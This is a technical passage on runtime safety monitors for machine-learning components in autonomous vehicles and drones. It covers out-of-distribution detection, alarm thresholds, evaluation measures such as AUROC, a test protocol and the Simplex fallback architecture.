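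- An OOD monitor compares the model's input with the training data, without using the model.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for abnormal values inside the model or in its output. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, so developers should judge this monitor by how well it detects errors.

Many researchers also use "OOD detection" for methods that examine the model's internal values. Dario and colleagues object that these methods can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that the model processes incorrectly, because either can produce unusual internal values.

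Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show why one type of monitor is not enough. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, and checking the car's location would prevent the problem. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered, so an OOD monitor might notice it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Only an out-of-model-scope monitor has much chance of detecting that failure.

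### Checking declared conditions

An ODD monitor is mostly a list of rules. For the street with the parked vans, where the ODD excludes snow and speeds above 50 km/h, the monitor could work as follows.

1. The developers turn each limit into something measurable. "No snow" might become "no precipitation when the air is below 3 °C".
2. The monitor reads the sensors and treats missing, outdated or implausible values as violations. Hodge and colleagues mention software that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 °F, which is just below freezing, would then pass as a hot day.
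3. It converts the readings into the quantities that the ODD uses.
4. It compares them with the limits and allows for measurement error. If the measured speed can be 2 km/h too low, the alarm has to come at 48 km/h.
5. It raises an alarm if any rule fails.

Rules like these are far easier to verify than a neural network. But they cover only conditions that somebody named and a sensor can measure, so the snow rule would miss black ice on a dry, sunny morning.

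*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the German Aerospace Center's flight test of an ODD monitor. The test used a drone that stood in for an air taxi and detected people on its landing site with a downward-facing camera. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical, and marked areas of an airfield. Satellite navigation gave the drone's height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracted the terrain height on a map to get the height above the ground.

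The team made 12 flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On several flights it deliberately left the ODD, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. It recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random.

| Images | Labelled figures detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Inside the ODD | 87% | 96% |

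The detector clearly worked better inside the ODD, but the size of the improvement depends on the flight plan. More flights at 80 metres would probably have lowered the detector's overall scores and made the monitor look more useful. The detector missed 13% of the figures inside the ODD, where this monitor raises no alarm. The team calculated the improvement after the flights and had not connected the monitor to the autopilot. Because the detector was trained on real aerial photographs, the tests don't show how well an ODD monitor protects a model trained on simulated ones.

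### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An OOD monitor needs numbers that describe the input. Torens and colleagues used an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (which is low when contrast is low) and share of edge pixels. On the last flight, they blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the share of edge pixels never rose above 0.01, while it was at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A monitor that used only the other three measures would therefore have missed the blur.

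Checking each number separately can also miss unusual combinations, so the team used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers vary together.

1. The developers calculate the chosen features for every training image and write them as a vector *x*.
2. They calculate the average vector *μ* and the covariance matrix *S*, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
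3. For each new image, the monitor calculates *d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)], where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*.
4. It raises an alarm if *d* exceeds a cutoff.

Suppose brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, so brighter images nearly always have more edges. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the training average. An image two above in brightness but two below in edges, as might happen when glare washes out the scene, has a distance of 8.9. The straight-line distance is 2.8 in both cases.

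Developers can apply the same formula to features from an inner layer of the model, which may describe a scene's content better than brightness does. A monitor that uses these features is an out-of-model-scope monitor in Dario and colleagues' terminology.

Another approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) mentions two such monitors for cars, SelfOracle and DeepGuard. The basic method has four steps.

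1. The developers train the autoencoder on the model's training images to minimise the reconstruction error, (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)². Here *x*ᵢ is the value of a pixel, *x̂*ᵢ is its rebuilt value, and the sum runs over all *n* pixels.
2. They record the errors for other images of the same kind.
3. In operation, the monitor compresses and rebuilds each new image and calculates its error.
4. It raises an alarm if the error is larger than nearly all the recorded ones, perhaps for several images in a row.

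The autoencoder is meant to learn to rebuild only what it has often seen, so a high error should indicate something unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar object may be too small to raise the average error much. Suppose the typical error is 0.010 and a child in a cardboard box takes up 1% of the image. If the error in that area is nine times as high, the average rises only to 0.0108. Calculating the error separately for small patches would make the box stand out, but it would also flag harmless things such as unusual billboards.

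### Looking for signs of a model error

The simplest out-of-model-scope monitor rejects outputs with low confidence. This is weak on its own because a closed-set classifier can classify a fault it has never seen with 99% confidence. Developers can also train several models and reject outputs when the models disagree, or check whether a model's outputs are consistent over time. A consistency check for the car's camera could use these steps.

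1. The monitor follows each detected object from image to image and estimates its speed.
2. It predicts where the object should appear in the next image.
3. It matches the new detections to these predictions by how much they overlap.
4. It counts contradictions, such as an object that vanishes in plain view, jumps an impossible distance, or changes from "person" to "litter".
5. It raises an alarm if the same object causes, say, three contradictions within ten images.

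The racing drone MonoRace used a similar principle to reject gate corners that appeared in impossible places. A consistency check could reveal that the model detects a child at dusk in only every other image, but it would miss the error if the model labeled a box as litter every time, because the labels would be consistent.

### What three monitors achieved on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared one monitor of each type on the task of finding a runway in a camera image during landing. They started with 12,212 synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and found that only 64% were inside their ODD. They kept those and split them by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. Then they trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector.

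The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a cone of normal approaches, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with at most 10° of roll. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the data contained no weather information to check. The OOD monitor used the same four image properties as the German flight tests and rejected an image if any of them was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

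The out-of-model-scope monitor used a box abstraction. For every correct detection in the training images, the team recorded the values from the detector's last layer before the output. They sorted these into groups and stored the range of each value within each group. These ranges define a box around the group. In operation, the monitor rejected a detection if its values fell outside every box.

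The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The team counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, and a detection had to overlap closely with the true runway. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The published detection rate of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, so the figures don't quite agree. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

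| Monitors | Errors caught, % of all images | Errors missed, % of all images | Correct results rejected, % of all images | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
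| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors but also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider such losses too high for safety-critical use.

The results for the ODD and OOD monitors are even less encouraging in the last column. A monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in about 20% of the images it rejected, and these two did barely better. The detector evidently handled many images from outside the approach cone or with unusual brightness. Rejecting an image from outside the ODD may still be right, because the developers have made no safety claim there, but on this test it did little to remove errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor was far more selective.

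Dario and colleagues report a gain of 9.7% from combining the three types of monitor, while the separate gains sum to 12.7%. They conclude that the types complement each other because these figures are close, but the closeness is weak evidence that the types detect different kinds of error. Three monitors that each caught as large a share of errors as the real ones, but at random and independently of one another, would together have caught 10.2%.

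A second test supports the claim better. The team added blur, frost-like distortion, fog, excess brightness or noise to the images at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the recorded positions stayed the same. The OOD monitor caught every error in the noisy images and in those with medium or strong blur, mainly because it rejected almost all of those images. In the thickest fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector handled 71% correctly. Under medium frost-like distortion, it caught only 16% of the errors.

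The out-of-model-scope monitor did much worse. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and this monitor caught only 6% of those errors. One likely reason is that it examines the model's detections, so it has no values to compare with the boxes when the detector finds nothing in a noisy image. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out corrupted images with an OOD monitor first and leaving the finer decisions to the out-of-model-scope monitor.

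### Forecasting danger

Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, as the results for fog show. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing gravity and the pole's length and mass often produced movements very unlike those in training, but in many of these cases the controller still kept the pole within 12° of vertical. They therefore propose a monitor that forecasts whether the system will break a safety rule.

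Sharifi and colleagues developed such a forecast for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so the safety measure *g* is 5 metres minus the true distance, and a value of zero or less is a violation. The monitor receives the last nine seconds of *g* and of the network's estimates, together with fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It forecasts a range of probable values of *g* for each of the next three seconds.

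A cautious version of the monitor can use the pessimistic end of that range. Suppose the aircraft is 4.2 metres from the line, so *g* is 0.8 metres. The middle forecast may be that *g* falls to 0.3, but this version raises an alarm if there is a 0.5% chance that *g* falls to −0.2 or lower.

The team trained and tested several forecasters on 1,996 simulated runs. The table shows the results of the best one, including for a second rule, which requires the aircraft's heading to stay within 5° of the centreline.

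| Rule and forecast | Violations missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, middle forecast | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Distance, cautious forecast | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Heading, middle forecast | 38% | 20% |
| Heading, cautious forecast | 7% | 69% |

The distance results probably overstate how well the method works. In many runs the aircraft steadily followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline, and a violation that has already begun is easy to forecast. The heading results are probably a better guide to how well the method forecasts sudden violations. The monitor also needs the true distance from the centreline, so the aircraft must have another way to measure it, such as satellite navigation.

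A fixed forecaster may become unreliable in new conditions, so Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts a safety allowance according to the forecaster's recent errors. In one of their tests, a small simulated car must stay 0.3 metres from the walls of a corridor.

1. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five.
2. The monitor calculates the predicted safety measure *ĝ*, which is the smallest predicted distance to a wall minus 0.3 metres.
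3. Five steps later, it calculates the true *g* and stores the error *ĝ* − *g*. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
4. It chooses an allowance *C* that a share *δ*ₜ of the stored errors exceed, and raises an alarm if *ĝ* is below *C*.
5. It updates the share with *δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ). Here *δ* is the target share of excessive errors, *γ* sets the speed of adjustment, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise.

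Lin and colleagues set *δ* to 0.1 and *γ* to 0.005. Each excessive error then lowers *δ*ₜ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and any other error raises *δ*ₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one error in ten is excessive.

The method guarantees that the share of excessive errors approaches 10% over a long run, however much conditions change. With these settings, the share after *T* steps is at most 10% plus 21/*T*, or 12.1% after 1,000 steps. Ordinary conformal prediction, on which autoSAFE bases its threshold, guarantees this only if new data comes from the same source as the calibration data.

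But the guarantee applies to an average, not to any particular moment. If *δ*ₜ starts at 0.1, the update rule permits 23 excessive errors in a row, possibly all at the same sharp corner, before the allowance becomes unlimited and the alarm stays on permanently.

The guarantee also does not limit the share of dangerous events that the monitor misses. When the team removed five of the car's 21 lidar rays, the errors stayed within the guaranteed limits, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the violations. Training an additional forecaster on the runs with large errors raised this to 94%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. This remedy requires data from the new condition, so it cannot help the first time the system encounters that condition.

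Finally, Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has perfect knowledge of the map, the car's position and all obstacles. If the perception system filters out a cardboard box as litter, the monitor calculates *g* without it.

### Calibrating a monitor after training on simulated data

A monitor fitted on synthetic images may flag every real image as unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they left the real footage in their data set out of the test. Their results on noisy images suggest it could be serious. Even the weakest noise made the OOD monitor reject 99.8% of the images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Real cameras also add noise, though usually less, as well as lens flaws and compression that a simulator may not reproduce.

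Widening the monitor's limits until real images pass can hide the faults it should detect. Suppose edge values range from 0.15 to 0.25 in synthetic images and from 0.30 to 0.40 in sharp real ones. If the monitor accepts everything from 0.15 to 0.40, a badly blurred real image with a value of 0.20 will pass because that value is normal for a sharp synthetic image.

It is better to fit the monitor again on real data, for which developers need several kinds of recording.

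- Ordinary recordings from across the ODD define what is familiar. They should come from several vehicles and cameras, and an OOD monitor can use them without labels.
- Labelled real images show where the model is right and wrong. An out-of-model-scope monitor needs them because its purpose is to detect errors.
- Paired recordings of the same scene on a test track and in the simulator reveal which features change merely because an image is synthetic. Developers can then drop those features or correct for the difference.
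- Staged faults and oddities, such as a taped lens or a dummy in a box, show whether the monitor still responds. Developers should keep them for testing.

Fitting an OOD monitor on real recordings also makes it detect what is unusual on the road, which may differ from what is unusual for the model. If pedestrians with umbrellas are common in the recordings but absent from the simulator, the monitor will accept them even though the model has never trained on one. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a type of real scene to the monitor's fitting data only after checking that the model handles it correctly, much as Dario and colleagues built their boxes only from correct detections.

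The other monitors need real data as well. A simulator supplies the exact altitude or temperature, but real sensors have errors that the rules of an ODD monitor must allow for. Adaptive conformal prediction can adjust to real outcomes by itself, but this takes time, so developers should run it with a safety driver in charge before they rely on its alarms.

The table shows which monitors have a chance of noticing each kind of unexpected event on the street with the parked vans.

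| Unexpected event | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor | Danger forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination inside the ODD: a child runs out at dusk, in rain and glare | No, because every condition is within its limits | Possibly, if it measures features jointly | Possibly, if detections flicker or several models disagree | Yes, if the car detects the child in time |
| Condition outside the ODD: snow or black ice | Yes for snow, if a sensor measures it; black ice may pass | Probably for falling snow; unlikely for black ice, which barely changes the image | Possibly for snow, if it disturbs the detections | Possibly, once the car starts to slide |
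| Event nobody listed: a child in a cardboard box | No | Possibly, but a small object may disappear in an average | No, if the model steadily reports litter | Only if another sensor, such as lidar, reports a solid object |

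## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Most of these monitors raise an alarm when an anomaly score, such as a distance or a reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous events but also causes more false alarms. To choose the threshold well, developers need to know how rare dangerous events are and how much harm a missed event or a false alarm does.

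### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car drives through 1,000,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar and dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. That makes 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alarms are true. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

*π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*a*],

where *π* is the share of scenes that are dangerous, *m* is the miss rate and *a* is the false alarm rate. Catching all 100 dangerous scenes would raise the share only to 1%. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless scenes.

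If each scene lasts five seconds, this car has a false alarm about every eight minutes and a true one every 15 hours. That may be acceptable if the car responds by slowing slightly, but not if it makes an emergency stop. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a monitor or turn it off.

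An alarm that is probably false can still be worth raising. If *p* is the probability that a scene with a given score is dangerous, an alarm is worth raising when *p* times the harm it would prevent exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a needless fallback. If a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

The safety case also limits the miss rate. In the earlier example, the model alone would cause 2 accidents per million hours, and the fallback fails after 5% of alarms. If the acceptance criterion is 0.5 accidents per million hours, the developers need

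2 × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.05] ≤ 0.5,

so the monitor may miss at most 21% of the model's failures. The developers can choose the highest threshold that meets this limit with some margin, then check the false alarms. If there are too many, they need a better monitor, a gentler fallback or a narrower ODD. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a monitor in this way, with a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

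### Waiting for several frames

Developers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor raise an alarm only after several suspicious camera frames in a row. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each frame, the chance of it wrongly flagging any given three frames in a row would be one in a million.

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so an odd billboard that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If 1% of frames trigger a false alarm, and a false alarm is followed by another in the next frame 90% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 1% × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore does little about the billboard, although it does help with brief disturbances such as a corrupted frame or a flash of reflected light.

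Misses can persist in the same way, as with the box that the model keeps labelling as litter. Waiting for a third suspicious frame also uses up braking distance. At ten frames per second, that frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in that time. Developers should therefore test the complete alarm rule on continuous recordings and count separate alarms per hour instead of suspicious frames.

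### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

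The AUROC covers every threshold, but a system in operation uses only one or a few. Both hypothetical monitors in this table have an AUROC of 0.90.

| False alarm rate | Anomalies caught by monitor A | Anomalies caught by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Monitor A is much better for a car that can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of scenes. Monitor B is better if the car must catch every anomaly and can slow down in a fifth of harmless scenes.

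A respectable AUROC can also hide poor performance at every useful threshold. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, tested a monitor that rejects images when a classifier has low confidence. They used 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from another collection, and the AUROC was 0.857. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught only 28% of the unfamiliar images. When it caught 95%, 62% of its alarms were true, which means that it rejected about 57% of the familiar images. With one unfamiliar image in 10,000, as in the driving example, only about one alarm in 6,000 would be true. (The test was partly unfair to the monitor, because the two collections had some kinds of object in common.)

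Henriksson and colleagues therefore also plot the classifier's error rate on the images that the monitor accepts. To restore the classifier's original accuracy of 91.9%, the monitor had to reject 77% of all images, although only half were unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these tests count an unfamiliar input as an anomaly whether or not the model handles it correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong outputs. They point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they increased the brightness of images in three steps, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. These figures don't show at which step the images become unfamiliar.

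They then calculated how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate such a detector because they knew which images were familiar. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar or altered ones, and used two types of neural network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also makes errors on familiar images. The detector missed more errors, and also rejected many correct outputs, when the team had blurred the images, changed their brightness or manipulated them to deceive the model.

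The 7% would be far higher in most real driving, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of familiar scenes and on all unfamiliar ones. In a million scenes, 100 of them unfamiliar, it makes about 60,000 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes catches 100 of those errors, or less than 0.2%. Many of the other errors may be harmless, but a test that measures only unfamiliarity can't show which.

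Guérin and colleagues also found that which monitor looks best depends on the test. Of six monitors, the box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it was not clearly better than the others at detecting unfamiliar images. When the team fitted a simple version of it only on training images that the model had classified correctly, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision barely fell.

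Developers should therefore test for wrong outputs wherever they have labels. They still need unfamiliar inputs in the test as well.

### Safety gained and availability lost

Many wrong outputs never lead to an accident, and some alarms come too late to prevent one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures that compare the whole system with and without the monitor. If *S* is a score for safety and *M* a score for progress with the task, the measures are:

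- safety gain = average of (*S* with the monitor − *S* without it)
- residual hazard = average of (*S* with a perfect model − *S* with the monitor)
- availability cost = average of (*M* without the monitor − *M* with it)

The team applied them to a scene in the driving simulator CARLA that is much like the street with the parked vans. A pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if detections change implausibly between frames. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing patches.

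| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of detection errors with little loss by that measure, but it prevented only half the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell so much because each run ended at the first alarm, which meant an early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time. Even if false alarms were independent and occurred in only 1% of frames, 89% of these 220-frame runs would end early. Availability would fall less if the car could drive on after a false alarm.

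The accident figures are rough because they correspond to only eight runs with an accident. The monitor prevented four of these accidents, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would be on a road. The experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters, but it is weak evidence about how many accidents such monitors prevent.

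False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another test, Guerin and colleagues used a monitor to check emergency landing sites for a drone. It rejected about 80% of the unsafe sites the model proposed. But when the team scored the places where the drone would have landed, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. If the monitor rejects a safe site and no other is available, the drone has to stop its motors and parachute down wherever it is.

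### What a monitor can't learn from familiar examples

A mathematical guarantee would be valuable for events that nobody can test, but in 2022 a team led by Zhen Fang showed that one may be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result and examined which assumptions make detection possible.

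The monitor learns only from familiar examples, which limits how reliable it can be. If the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar, no monitor can always classify it correctly. For example, a closed box may look the same to a camera whether or not a child is inside. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can remain impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in the gaps between the examples. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee a low error rate in every case, however many familiar examples it uses.

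Each of the following assumptions, added to the condition that the two kinds of input never overlap, makes detection learnable.

- Every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept anything within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.
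- The probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly. This limits how much of the probability can hide in a narrow gap between examples.
- The familiar inputs have a probability density and form a convex region, so everything on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar.

Under the distance or smoothness assumption, developers who know a maximum size for the familiar region can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Under the convexity assumption, they can't, even if they know the size.

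All of these are assumptions about the world, and developers cannot check them for events they haven't thought of. In the earlier example of slow boron dilution, each stretch of reactor data looks close to something familiar, which violates the distance assumption. The deliberate hole in the collision avoidance data violates the convexity assumption. A safety case should therefore state which assumption its monitor relies on and name some events that would probably break it.

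### Testing on anomalies the developers chose

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that monitors may succeed in practice partly because the usual test data has convenient properties. Developers who choose both the training data and the anomalies can easily produce such properties. For example, Henriksson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny highway. They tested it on highway images with added fog and on simulated city streets, and its AUROC was a perfect 1 in both tests.

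This shows that the monitor can distinguish fog and city streets from a sunny highway in one simulator, but not whether it would detect a mattress in the lane. The anomalies changed most of the image, so the monitor may have needed to detect only a crude overall difference. It may also have learned to detect the way the simulator draws fog.

The test is circular because the developers' assumptions determine both what the monitor learns and which anomalies they test it on. Anything they overlook, such as the child in the box, is missing from both. Setting the threshold on the same anomalies makes the result look even better. Generating anomalies with a large pretrained model may not solve this. Hodge and colleagues warn that such data starts from the existing data set and can reinforce its biases.

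Developers can reduce the problem by asking people outside the team to choose the anomalies from accident reports and fleet logs, and to keep them secret until the threshold is final. The outsiders will also overlook some events, but probably not all the same ones as the developers.

### Training a monitor on degraded data

Vardal and colleagues degrade data to teach a monitor to recognize when a model becomes unreliable. Their example is a speed-sign classifier with 98% accuracy on clean images. They applied every combination of haze and blur, each at five strengths including zero, to 4,110 images. This gave 25 versions of the data set, with 102,750 images in total.

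The team then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigned the version to one of three levels. The car may drive normally if accuracy is at least 70%, must limit its speed between 40% and 70%, and must stop or hand over to a person below 40%. A second neural network learned to predict the level from a single image and was right on 92% of the test images.

The advantage of this method is that the monitor learns how strongly a disturbance affects the classifier, so it can ignore mild haze. But the 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 of the 25 versions were in the "normal" level and a monitor that always answered "normal" would be right 60% of the time. The test also used the same kinds and strengths of degradation as the training. And the team shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training set would have contained other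 versions of almost every test image.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how the monitor would respond to snow on the lens or to real fog, which obscures distant objects more than near ones. Developers could find out more by withholding a whole kind of degradation and by testing on actual bad weather. They would also need to justify the 70% limit, because it lets a car drive normally while it misreads up to three signs in ten.

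### How good the evidence is

In their October 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues call OOD detection vital for autonomous systems but find large gaps in the evidence. They criticise some researchers for treating "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, or a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety. They warn that a 1% failure rate can be enough to cause serious hazards, and for safety-critical systems they consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC.

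Test results also depend heavily on which anomalies researchers choose, and fields other than image analysis lack standard data sets and baselines. Most studies examine how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, but not how the whole system then behaves. Very few report how long the monitor takes to respond, and even fewer give its worst-case time. The worst case matters because a monitor that usually responds within 30 milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second could let a car at 50 km/h travel 7 metres before the alarm.

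### A test protocol

Developers could test a monitor as follows.

1. Derive the maximum miss rate and the maximum time to an alarm from the safety case. Set a limit on false alarms per hour that suits the fallback.
2. Ask people outside the development team to collect anomalies, including small objects and events that closely resemble familiar ones. Use real recordings or staged scenes where possible.
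3. Use separate recordings to fit the monitor, set the threshold and run the final test. As with the withheld accident types, keep some types of anomaly back until the final test.
4. Fix the threshold and the number of frames the monitor waits for. Then count false alarms per hour on long, continuous recordings from ordinary operation, separately for conditions such as rain and dusk.
5. Run the monitor together with the model on the withheld anomalies and on familiar scenes. Record whether the model was right and whether the monitor raised an alarm, and report the worst type as well as the average. Compare the result with a monitor that rejects the same share of inputs at random.
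6. Use enough independent events. To support a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch all of 59 events, or 92 of 93.
7. Test the complete system in a simulator and on a track, with realistic braking and the monitor's worst-case delay on the actual hardware. Calculate the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.
8. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the sensors or the ODD, because the results apply only to the combination that the developers tested.

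## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safe. Developers can choose among several responses, from mildest to most drastic: let the system continue with tighter limits, switch to a simpler, verified controller, bring the machine to a minimal risk condition, or stop operating the whole fleet in a particular environmental or operating condition.

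Tighter limits are suitable when most alarms are false. On the street with the parked vans, the car could slow from 50 to 30 km/h, cutting its stopping distance from 18 metres to about 7.5. But the learned model would still be driving, so it has to be right most of the time. Switching to a simpler controller takes the model out of the decision, but the controller can usually do only part of the model's job, such as braking in a straight line. A minimal risk condition ends the trip. Withdrawing the fleet, for example by keeping every car off the roads during a storm, also protects cars whose monitors would have raised no alarm, but the operator has to anticipate the hazard.

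Developers can combine these responses by setting several thresholds on one anomaly score. In an invented example, a needless slowdown causes 1 unit of harm, a needless stop causes 50, and a dangerous event with no response causes 1,000. Slowing prevents 60% of the harm from a dangerous event, and stopping prevents all of it. Slowing is then better than not responding when the probability of danger is above about 0.2%, and stopping is better than slowing above about 11%.

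### Switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without risking a crash. It also suits learned controllers. On the example street, it would work as follows.

1. Engineers build a complex controller that does the whole job and a simple one that does little but that they can verify thoroughly. Here the complex controller is the learned driving model, and the simple one brakes at 7 m/s².
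2. They define the states that the system must never enter, such as contact with a solid object.
3. They calculate the recoverable region. It contains every state from which the simple controller can still avoid the forbidden ones, allowing for delays and disturbances.
4. In operation, a small decision program checks several times a second whether the complex controller could take the system out of this region before the next check.
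5. If it could, the program gives control to the simple controller at once.
6. The program returns control only when the system is well inside the region again, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

A system that starts inside the region stays there, because either the next step keeps it inside or the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible. This argument doesn't depend on why the model was wrong or whether anyone foresaw the event.

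It does depend on switching early enough. The car can recover if

*d* ≥ *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to an obstacle, *v* the speed, *t* the brake delay of 0.3 seconds and *b* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, this requires 18 metres. If the program checks every 0.1 seconds and the model could accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime, the switch has to happen at about 20 metres. If the program waited until the car was 15 metres away, the simple controller would brake perfectly and the car would still hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

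The protection also fails if the engineers calculate the region wrongly. On black ice, where the car may brake at only 1 m/s², it needs about 100 metres to stop. The program must also measure *d* without the learned model, which may have discarded the cardboard box as litter. The calculation must treat the edge of the visible clear space as an obstacle, in case a child steps out from there.

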